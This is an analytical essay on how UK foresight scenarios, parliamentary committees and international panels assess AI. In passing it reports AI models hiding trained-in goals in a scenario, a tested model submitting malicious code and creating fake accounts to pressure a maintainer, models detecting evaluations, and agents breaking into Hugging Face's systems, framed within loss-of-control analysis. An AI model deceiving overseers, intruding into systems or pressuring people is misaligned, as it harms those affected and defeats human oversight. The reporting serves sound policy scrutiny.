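- *Transformation Economy*: two American companies hold nearly the whole market, British unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit flows abroad.

Progress accelerates in the last:

- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and the leading system hides goals that it picked up in training while it runs critical infrastructure.

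Pairing the scenarios was a good idea. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* have the same capability score but very different security, so an official can see how much of the harm depends on who has access to the models and how well defences work.

The scenarios omit a future in which very capable AI is adopted slowly, since every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges in its list of limitations that this could happen if access is restricted or if legal and organisational barriers persist. The present already looks a little like this. By the office's account, AI surpassed experts in certain domains in 2026, while only around one in four British firms used it, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

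### What the revised scores mean

Annex C of the 2026 edition matches each new scenario to the closest earlier one and lists the main changes. The table below gives the full scores, with 2024 first and 2026 second.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety / security | Use / adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | new: 1 | 3 → 3 |
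| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | new: 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | new: 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | new: 5 | 2 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (merged into Take-Off) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

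The scores in the capability column can't be compared directly because the scale has changed. GO-Science explains that a score of 1 in 2026 still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The "Wild West" scenario scored 3 for a 2030 in which AI had improved moderately and made convincing videos and cloned voices. *Open Frontier* scores only 1, although its AI is far more capable, writing nearly all code and beating experts at cybersecurity by 2030.

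When *Slow Burn* replaced "AI Disappoints", the score stayed at 1, but the scenario shifted in a similar way. In the older version, businesses that had overcome the practical obstacles used semi-autonomous agents in 2030, and most systems needed close human oversight. Real systems passed that level several years before 2030. A set of scenarios should at least bracket what happens, but the lowest scenario in this set was the first to fail, and it underestimated AI, as Lighthill had. In Annex C, the office writes that AI is now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

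The new lowest scenario, *Slow Burn*, may also prove too low. In it, AI in 2030 still has trouble producing novel insights, and it outperforms experts in fields including software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. Mathematics joins the examples only in the two scenarios where progress continues, but AI was solving long-open problems within months of publication, so *Slow Burn* already looks out of date on mathematics in 2026. Its other limits may still hold, because GO-Science expects the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as it can with many proofs.

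The largest revision is the fall in the safety score from 4 in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" to 1 in *Take-Off*. In the 2023 version, evaluators already could not tell whether the system was concealing things because it recognised a test, but the scenario scored well because the system had passed the agreed checks. In the 2026 version the system is deceiving its operators, and the score reflects that. The office says the new score fits the scenario's themes better. This is reasonable, though *Take-Off* also had to absorb the themes of "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which had scored 1. The worry that systems might recognise tests showed good foresight. The office placed it near 2030, and by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use.

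Annex C lists the changes but omits four one-point ones, two for *Transformation Economy* and two for *Take-Off*. It also says the access score for *Slow Burn* rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself and the description of its chart both give 3. The 2 is probably left over from a draft. The annex gives three different dates for the earlier report: April 2025 in its heading on the web, April 2024 in the contents list of the GO-Science PDF, and January 2024 in the table inside. These errors don't change the stories, but the conflicting access scores matter to a department that wants to know whether the office thinks access to AI will be poor or middling if progress slows.

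### Leaving out the government and the odds

In both editions, the office left any new action by the British government out of the scenarios so that departments could use them to test policies. A department adds a policy to each scenario and asks what happens. If the scenario already contained a British policy, the test would measure the combined effect of both policies. GO-Science called these scenarios "policy off" and conceded that it is implausible to imagine a government doing nothing until 2030.

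One of the main findings in 2026 is that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios cannot show how much difference intervention would make, because the rule excludes any by the UK. The rule does not apply to other governments. In *Take-Off*, the American companies merge into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector, while the UK does not respond.

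The office added *Augmented Growth*, its most hopeful scenario, to balance risks and opportunities, but the scenario seems to entirely break the method's rule against including policy action. It scores highly for security and cooperation partly because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which the UK belongs, set shared safety standards. Britain could hardly have helped to set these standards without a policy.

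GO-Science also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, saying this was outside the report's scope. It argued that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. But officials still have to decide how much attention each scenario deserves, and without guidance from the office they will make their own judgments.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios in a case study that the office printed as a model for others. Its staff assumed high AI capability, kept *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. They made the remaining three more extreme and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and outside experts. Choosing hard cases for a stress test is defensible, and on the record so far the decision to discount slow progress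 looks sound. But it was still a judgement about likelihood, made by a department with no particular expertise in forecasting AI. It also removed *Open Frontier*, the only scenario in which criminals with cheap, freely available models outpace the defenders, which hospitals have good reason to worry about.

The office asks departments to work out for themselves what to monitor to tell which of its five scenarios is unfolding. Tracking AI capability will not help much at first, because progress in *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* slows only after 2028, and the decisive advances in *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* come from 2029 onwards. Until then, a run of impressive new models would be consistent with all five scenarios.

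## How do parliaments assess AI?

GO-Science consulted experts in closed workshops, and its staff wrote the scenarios. Parliamentary committees also rely on experts, but they question them in public, and politicians from several parties then have to agree on what the answers mean. In 2023 and 2024, one committee in each House at Westminster examined general-purpose AI this way. Both made predictions, some of which were short-term enough to check now.

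### From a call for evidence to a reply

An inquiry starts with terms of reference, a short statement of what the committee wants to know. For its *Large language models* inquiry, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked what needed to happen "over the next 1–3 years" for the UK to respond to the technology. Anyone could send written evidence until 5 September 2023. The peers also chose people to question at hearings, and the clerks numbered all 145 questions so that the report could cite the answers.

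The chair then brings a draft to a private meeting. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, includes the minutes of one such meeting. On 19 July 2023, eight of the committee's eleven MPs met and agreed to paragraphs 1 to 124 and the summary, with no recorded amendments or votes. Members usually settle differences over wording beforehand, so readers can't tell which parts were contested. The government has two months to reply after publication.

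### The Lords on large language models

*Large language models and generative AI*, published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 February 2024, looked three years ahead. A different committee had reported on AI in 2018. The thirteen peers on the 2024 committee, chaired by the Conservative Tina Stowell, heard 41 witnesses and received over 900 pages of written evidence. At least seven of the witnesses spoke for companies that train large models, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI sent only a written submission, and Anthropic is not on the witness list.

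| What the peers expected | By when | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freely downloadable models will multiply but probably won't beat the best closed ones across a broad set of tests. | February 2027 | Right. The best of them are some months behind. |
| There is a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in solving real-world problems. | February 2027 | Happened, most clearly in programming. |
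| Developers may use AI to automate some of the work of building AI. | February 2027 | Happened, on a large scale. |
| Widespread unemployment across sectors is not plausible. | "Imminent" | Right so far. |
| A catastrophe, with over 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, is not likely. | February 2027 | Right, with two months to go. |
| Existential risks will almost certainly not materialise in three years, and highly likely not in ten. | 2027 and 2034 | The first looks safe. The second has seven years to run. |

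This is a good record, but some of the predictions were worded as things that "may occur", which almost any outcome would have fit. Two more predictions, from the research group Epoch, were that the cost of developing a leading model would reach between $600 million and $3 billion, and that developers would run out of high-quality public text. Companies publish too little about their budgets and data for outsiders to check either prediction properly.

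The predictions about sudden leaps and about AI building AI have held up best, because they could easily have been wrong. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. For these two predictions, the boldest in the report, the peers cited GO-Science's 2023 paper, academic work and essays on specialist websites, but no witnesses.

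The peers' judgement about the kind of risk to expect has proved less accurate. They thought AI would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper during the three years, with effects ranging from "minor" to "moderate" on the scale of the National Risk Register. That describes most of the known harm so far, but two cases from 2026 do not fit that description. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The test ran with cyber safeguards off, and the institute found that no harm resulted. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

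The weakest passage is on existential risk, which the peers called "exaggerated" in their summary. At one hearing, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to supply what current systems lacked. At the same hearing, Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, said he saw no strong existential risk from language models. The peers also cited a survey that estimated a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. To support the claim that such worries distract from more immediate risks, they cited a lawyer and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

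The peers' wording made their conclusion less reassuring than they seem to have intended. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80 to 90 percent. If the peers used the phrase the same way, they left a 10 to 20 percent chance that an existential risk would materialise within a decade, which doesn't fit with calling it a "remote chance" in the same paragraph.

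The most useful finding came from questioning an official. Angela McLean told the peers that scientists understand the warning signs of a pandemic well, but that for the more catastrophic AI risks "we do not have that spelled out". The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot". They wanted the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to publish the engineering pathways that could lead to a catastrophe, and the warning signs, as an immediate priority. They also recommended:

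- mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, with powers to suspend a release or recall a model
- a public register of AI risks
- a study of whether the government should acquire a language model of its own
- a decision on copyright, including new law if necessary

Yet their main message to ministers was that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should give more attention to opportunities. The two parts are compatible, since a government can both test dangerous models and fund start-ups. But a minister who read only the summary could take it as permission to give the tests less attention.

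### What the government did with it

The reply from the science secretary, Michelle Donelan (Donelan 2024), is dated 17 April, two weeks late, and appeared on 2 May. She agreed that language models would change the world as much as the internet had, and that it was too early for a law aimed solely at them. She thought a government-owned model was unsuitable for now and might not be feasible. She accepted that voluntary commitments on testing would not be enough in the end and that "some binding measures will ultimately be required", but she gave no date for them.

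She answered the committee's fourteen findings and recommendations on risk together. She described the institute's plans for testing models and a central team that was already building a risk register, but did not say whether the institute would publish warning signs. The procedure requires a reply, but not an answer to each recommendation.

Stowell wrote back on the day the reply came out. She called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. In a second letter two weeks later, Donelan (2024) conceded that copyright law might need clarifying but announced no bill. Donelan's party lost power in the July general election. The Lords did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, more than nine months after publication (Hansard, *Large Language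 Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

### The Commons on governing AI

The Commons science committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out. By the time it published an interim report, on 31 August 2023, it had heard 24 witnesses and received over 100 written submissions. ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph of the introduction, and the MPs said so in the second.

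The MPs set out twelve "challenges" for anyone governing AI, including bias, privacy, liability, jobs and the risk to human life. The list has lasted well because it consisted mostly of problems and predicted little. Their main statement about the nature of the technology has dated quickly. They wrote that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", because people instruct a tool and use what it produces. Whether any machine is sentient remains an open question, but AI now helps to build its successors, and agents make many decisions during a long task. The committee had reason to be more careful, since Patrick Vallance had told it that the large models had surprised even people very close to the field.

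The MPs also quoted, without endorsing it, a June 2023 warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the government, that models expected within two years could pose threats that would "kill many humans, not all humans". No such attack had happened by June 2025, but Clifford was talking about what models would make possible. He was closer to correct on that point, given that companies could not rule out in 2025 that their models could help people make biological weapons.

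Their most urgent recommendation was a short AI bill in the King's Speech that November. The MPs warned that without one, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, because an election was due. They also wanted their twelve challenges to form the basis of the AI Safety Summit. The government's reply was due at the end of October. According to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, it came on 16 November, two weeks after the summit and nine days after a King's Speech with no AI bill in it. There was still no AI law at the end of 2025, so legislation has taken slightly longer than the MPs forecast.

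A committee can keep asking questions after it has received a reply. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records 67 questions that MPs put to Donelan and her department's most senior official, Sarah Munby, in December 2023. The committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), drew on 33 witnesses. The MPs agreed it on 23 May 2024, the day after the Prime Minister called the election, and published it two days before Parliament was dissolved. The committee then ceased to exist, leaving the next government to reply.

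The final report was more cautious than the interim one. The MPs had wanted a bill at once, but now thought the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. They had said AI governance had to be an international undertaking, but now doubted that a global regime was realistic or even desirable. They proposed what they called provisional answers to each of the twelve challenges. But they judged the £10 million set aside to prepare regulators for AI "clearly insufficient".

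The MPs called it a major concern that companies might be refusing the AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. Access has since improved. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes its test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The MPs also said governments should accept that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable" and should test what the models produce instead. That advice looks weaker than it did in 2024. In 96 percent of cases in the same test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do in use. Researchers have also made some progress in reading the inside of models, a prospect the MPs had largely dismissed.

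### Offices that write their own analysis

In a technology assessment office, staff or hired experts write the analysis, and politicians mostly choose the subject and decide what to do with the result.

The first parliamentary office for assessing technology was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, created by a 1972 law. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, approved its studies. It published more than 700 reports. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own, and the office closed in September 1995. Critics also complained that its studies often took about two years, longer than many legislative debates. Congress withdrew the money but never repealed the law, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

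Part of the old office's work passed to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which ran a trial technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. It has since assessed generative AI, and usually offers Congress policy options rather than recommendations. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings. Neither has a bipartisan board of legislators like the one that chose the old office's subjects and helped show that its studies weren't partisan.

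European parliaments built offices on several models:

- **POST**, in the UK since 1989, has a small staff that writes short briefings, usually four pages, from interviews and published research, and sends them to outside experts for review.
- **TAB**, in Germany since 1990, has its office in Berlin. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs it for the Bundestag.
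- **OPECST**, in France since 1983, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who carry out the studies themselves with staff support and sign them.
- **STOA**, at the European Parliament, is a panel of members that orders most of its studies from outside researchers.

TAB showed how fast such an office can work. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, it published Steffen Albrecht's background paper on the program. The paper explains how language models generate text, why they invent facts, and what they might change in education and public administration. It was much shorter than a full TAB study, which takes a year or more. The Commons committee was already holding hearings when the paper appeared, and published its interim report four months later.

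In November 2024 OPECST published *ChatGPT, et après ?*, by a deputy from the far-right National Rally, a conservative senator and a Socialist senator. The report recommended a single international organisation to govern AI, an idea the British MPs had thought neither realistic nor desirable six months earlier. Both reports had cross-party support, so such support shows that a conclusion is politically acceptable but is weak evidence that it is right.

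### Hearings, staff and follow-up

Committees can get facts that desk research cannot. McLean told the peers in public that there were no agreed warning signs. The peers also found that the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, would not say how the government thought copyright law applied to training models. This power is limited, though, and the government declined to say whether it was expanding its defences against AI-assisted crime when the peers wrote to ask.

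The evidence depends heavily on which witnesses are heard. Lyric Jain told the peers that a disinformation campaign like Russia's in the 2016 American election, which he said cost $10 million or more, would now cost about $1,000. He ran a company that sold protection against disinformation. That doesn't make his estimate wrong, but the peers printed it without an independent one beside it. Their specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, also held a senior post at the Alan Turing Institute, which gave evidence. He declared this and agreed not to share information about the inquiry or work on influencing policy on its core topics. The Commons business committee, whose inquiry into AI security has yet to report, instead heard first from former employees of the companies. They have interests and grievances of their own, but they can use first-hand knowledge to contradict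 a company's account.

Checking such evidence takes staff, and committees have few. Three people worked on the Lords inquiry: a clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer. The Commons committee listed ten staff for all its inquiries in 2024, including three specialists and a fellow on loan from POST. The AI Safety Institute had recruited 30 technical experts by April 2024. A defence ministry scientist told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2025 that the organisation of the ministry's science adviser had 120 to 140 people. A parliament that wants to test a company's claims probably needs more from an office like POST than one fellow per committee.

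Most committee reports are also one-offs. GO-Science replaced its scenarios and explained what it had changed, but the Commons committee did something similar only because it had chosen to publish an interim report. The three years covered by the Lords committee's predictions end in February 2027, and no rule requires its members to check how accurate they were.

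## How do international scientific panels assess a technology that changes while they write?

Most parliamentary committees report on AI once, but two international bodies assess it roughly every year and publish shorter papers in between. One is the team led by Yoshua Bengio that writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members have to agree among themselves. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and at least two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies' reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

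### One chair, many reviewers

The launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), credited the second edition to over 100 authors. That number seems to include the advisers, since the writing team had just over 30 members. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The combined draft then went to the governments' nominees, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to companies and civil society groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate". The governments' nominees had no vote on the text. Bengio made the final decisions, although according to a disclaimer the report does not necessarily represent his views either.

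Nominating a panel member commits a government to very little, so this arrangement implies less official support than it may appear to. The press release described the report as "backed" by a panel of nominees. Twenty-nine named governments nominated someone, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The governments include the UK, which commissioned the report, and China, India, France, Japan and Nigeria. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that has since been updated, names Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and summarises the findings but does not commit the government to acting on them.

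The United States is missing from the list, although the 2025 edition listed its Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 report and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements, as it did that January with the Paris climate accord. The report probably lost little, since many of its writers work at American universities. But most of the leading developers are American, so the government best placed to act on the findings did not sign the report.

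International summits have largely set the timetable for the International AI Safety Report. An interim report was published in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, followed by full reports in January 2025 for Paris and February 2026 for Delhi. Two shorter "key updates" appeared between the full reports, on capabilities in October 2025 and on technical safeguards that November.

### Forty members and a sign-off

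The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and limited its work to non-military AI. It required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied during a five-week open call. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, considering governments' nominations as well as expertise, region and gender.

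The General Assembly then approved the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close ties to state institutions, including a bank. Two Americans joined the panel despite their government's vote.

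After the vote, governments had no formal power over the panel's text. Its findings need no UN review or approval, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

The members first met on 3 March and had to publish by July. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no more say than the other members. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members added a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. Ressa said the writing itself took about a month and a half.

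In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them disagreed strongly enough to hold up the whole report. Bengio described their answer to the General Assembly in June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Each member would read the complete text and either sign off or refuse. The panel would state any refusal at the end of the report, and no member could veto the majority view. No member refused to sign off.

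That procedure protects the report from a single objector, but it seems a crude way to record disagreement. A member who thinks one paragraph on jobs is wrong must either refuse to sign the 50-page report or let the paragraph stand, and most will sign. All 40 members signed, which shows that none of them found the report unacceptable, but some may have disagreed with parts of it.

### Why neither body recommends policy

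The UN panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the day after the American government let Anthropic restore two models it had forced the company to withdraw. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Ressa replied that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the UN transcript. Bengio said that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel and make it harder to stick to the evidence. The General Assembly assigned policy discussions to a separate yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

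Bengio also argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. The same reasoning applies to the safety report, because the governments that nominated its advisers regulate AI in very different ways.

The UN panel has not kept strictly to the rule. Its members wrote that "proactive investment is needed" in the languages and cultures that AI serves badly, and suggested that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, may help. Ressa told journalists that the report's strongest directional claim was that governments should shift from moderating individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them. This is policy advice, even if the panel calls it something else. Both co-chairs also campaign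 on AI policy in their own names, which they are free to do. But listeners have to notice which role a co-chair is speaking in, and at the launch Ressa had to tell them she was no longer speaking as chair.

A reporter from Agence France-Presse raised the opposite objection, that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that scientists should join the policy debate, as many already do, but outside the panel.

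### How quickly the evidence ages

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be very hard for AI. On 1 July, the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the best score as 45%, up from 8% about 16 months earlier, using data up to May. On 9 November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had scored 74.2% with tools, about 29 points higher. Tools can raise a score, so some of the gain may not come from the model itself, but the panel's figure was already out of date.

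The UN panel's general conclusion that capabilities were rising rapidly became better supported over time, but some of its statements about what AI could not yet do were soon out of date. In July the panel listed "executing complex or multi-step projects" among the remaining limitations, but by December the strongest models were often finishing day-long software tasks. The panel had allowed for this, noting that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months and that, if this continued, agents would soon manage tasks that take people days or weeks.

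Writing on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later OpenAI announced results for o3, which did much better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming, scientific reasoning and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note saying that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He could add the note because he was responsible for the whole text. A panel of 40 that needed a consensus would have found it harder to add a page in the last weeks before publication.

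An annual report's schedule determines how far it can be expected to lag. If the writers stop collecting evidence *L* months before they publish, and the next edition comes out *T* months after this one, the newest evidence is *L* months old on publication day and *L* + *T* months old when its replacement arrives. Its average age is therefore *L* + *T*/2. For the UN report, *L* is about 1 and *T* about 10, because the panel has promised the next edition for a meeting in May 2027, so the average age is about six months. Publishing on the day the panel stopped collecting evidence would reduce the average only to five months, while publishing twice as often would reduce it to three and a half. Over the full 11 months between the end of evidence collection and the next edition, at the panel's own doubling rates, the tasks that AI can complete would become between three and nearly seven times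 as long.

Publishing papers more often helps more than drafting them faster. But even a report with a recent cut-off date can contain older evidence. Bengio told journalists that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, so the newest ones in a 2026 report may describe workers using the models of 2024. An official should treat a benchmark score as perhaps six months old and a finding about employment as older, even when both appear on the same page.

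The UN panel addresses ageing evidence with thematic briefs, short papers on one subject that it can issue at any time. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that members had discussed briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. But during the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel released an unedited brief on the incident so that world leaders gathering in New York could read it.

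*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the accompanying press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argues that loss of control becomes possible when an autonomous system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. In the panel's view, all three conditions were present in this incident, and people's success in stopping it does not ensure that they will keep control of more capable systems. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might follow. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

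### Does consensus hide the worst risks?

Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said it was the minimum that all the members agreed on. She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they work toward a middle position, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

But the panel has also described its rule in other ways. Bengio told the General Assembly that finding consensus sometimes meant keeping to what a sufficient majority agreed on. The report's disclaimer refers to "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. If every member accepted every statement, the report contains only the minimum they all agreed on. If a large majority was enough, some members may find parts of the report too strong, and it is closer to the middle of their opinions.

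The difference between what a panel can agree on and what its members think matters most for severe risks whose likelihood is in dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 10%, ten put it at 2%, and the other ten put it at half a percent. The average is about 5.6%, but the only statement all 40 can sign is that the chance is at least half a percent, about an eleventh of the average. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know the average and, even more, that half the panel said 10%. Consensus hides large disputed benefits in the same way, which worries developing countries more. Ressa said the panel debated risks and opportunities, and that members from the global South pressed for the opportunities.

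Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for two decades. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because no accepted model of them existed. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that year in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in Science, that the emphasis on agreement had sidelined a possibility policymakers needed to hear about. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists tend towards less alarming estimates because they fear looking unrestrained. But the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued as usual, and the actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than it had assumed.

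The ice sheets were missing from the IPCC's earlier sea-level projections because scientists could not model them, although critics often blame the panel's caution on governments. Both AI bodies have kept governments away from the text, so governments cannot weaken it, but the reports could still leave out risks that scientists cannot model. The IPCC's 2021 report is more instructive because it gave readers both the agreed figure and the disputed one, with the reason for the dispute. It projected a likely range of up to about a metre of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

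In its executive summary, the UN panel warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The summary doesn't indicate how likely members think these outcomes are, or how much they disagree. The brief on the Hugging Face incident was blunter, which suggests that a consensus panel can speak strongly once it has an incident to examine. That is some reassurance, but only about risks that cause small accidents before severe ones.

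Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the report for presenting a smoothed consensus when the panel's mandate is to document disagreements too. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating the panel. They want the panel to publish how it weighs evidence, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, much as the British representative had asked at the vote in February. But they also think the panel gave too much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. Their criticism therefore gives little support to the charge that consensus suppressed the worst risks, though the openness they request would help to settle it.

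There is still a good case for consensus. The panel's 40 members include citizens of Iran, Israel, Russia, China and the United States. When people with such different governments accept the same statement, a minister cannot easily dismiss it as one country's position. A report that lists every opinion is much easier to misuse, because each government can quote the scientist who suits it. Before the panel first met, sceptics doubted that such a varied membership could agree. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied in UN News (2026) that scientists from across the world had worked together even during the Cold War. The members' agreement is weaker evidence than 40 independent judgments would be, though, because they have mostly read the same studies.

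*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that a council of 40 governments should approve each annual report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The same majority could change the wording, and any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent. The experts who drafted the report would include "all credible positions" on each issue. The footnotes would have recorded political objections more openly than the UN's present arrangement does, but governments would have been able to rewrite the science. The rule about credible positions is more valuable, although somebody would have to decide which positions are credible. The UN panel could adopt this rule without the governments, and use it only for the few severe risks on which members differ widely. The chair of the safety report can include a disputed possibility on his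 own authority, and the 2026 edition gave several scenarios for 2030, drawing on OECD research.

The need for agreement can also weaken definitions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the UN panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored the reference to design in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio objects that this definition leaves out the people who build AI, so policies based on it may overlook their responsibility.

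Salvaggio is partly right. The phrase "human-defined objectives" had become inaccurate, because training can give a system goals that nobody chose, which is what worried the panel about the Hugging Face incident. But the panel could have written that people design and train these systems and kept the definition just as accurate. Salvaggio guesses that the wording comes from Bengio's concern with existential risk, though much of it follows the OECD's definition. He also acknowledges that the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm elsewhere in the report. But legislators tend to borrow definitions, as the EU did from the OECD, and they may adopt this one without the pages that correct it.

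## How are expert judgements about AI collected and combined?

GO-Science had experts vote on which scenarios to keep, and the 40 members of the UN panel negotiated a text that all of them could sign. Neither procedure produces a probability. Advisers who need one usually turn to expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' estimates. Risk analysts developed several of its methods for subjects like reactor accidents, where there are too few past cases to estimate a probability reliably. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to catastrophic risks from AI, where there are even fewer past cases.

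The methods differ mainly in how much the experts learn from each other before giving a final answer, and in whether those with good track records are given more weight.

### Asking once

In a one-off survey, the organisers define a population, write the questions, invite everybody or a sample, and tabulate the replies. Each person answers once and alone, so no respondent can sway another. Surveys of this kind are cheap enough to reach thousands of people. But a respondent who misreads a question never finds out, and the organisers seldom learn why somebody answered 0% or 90%.

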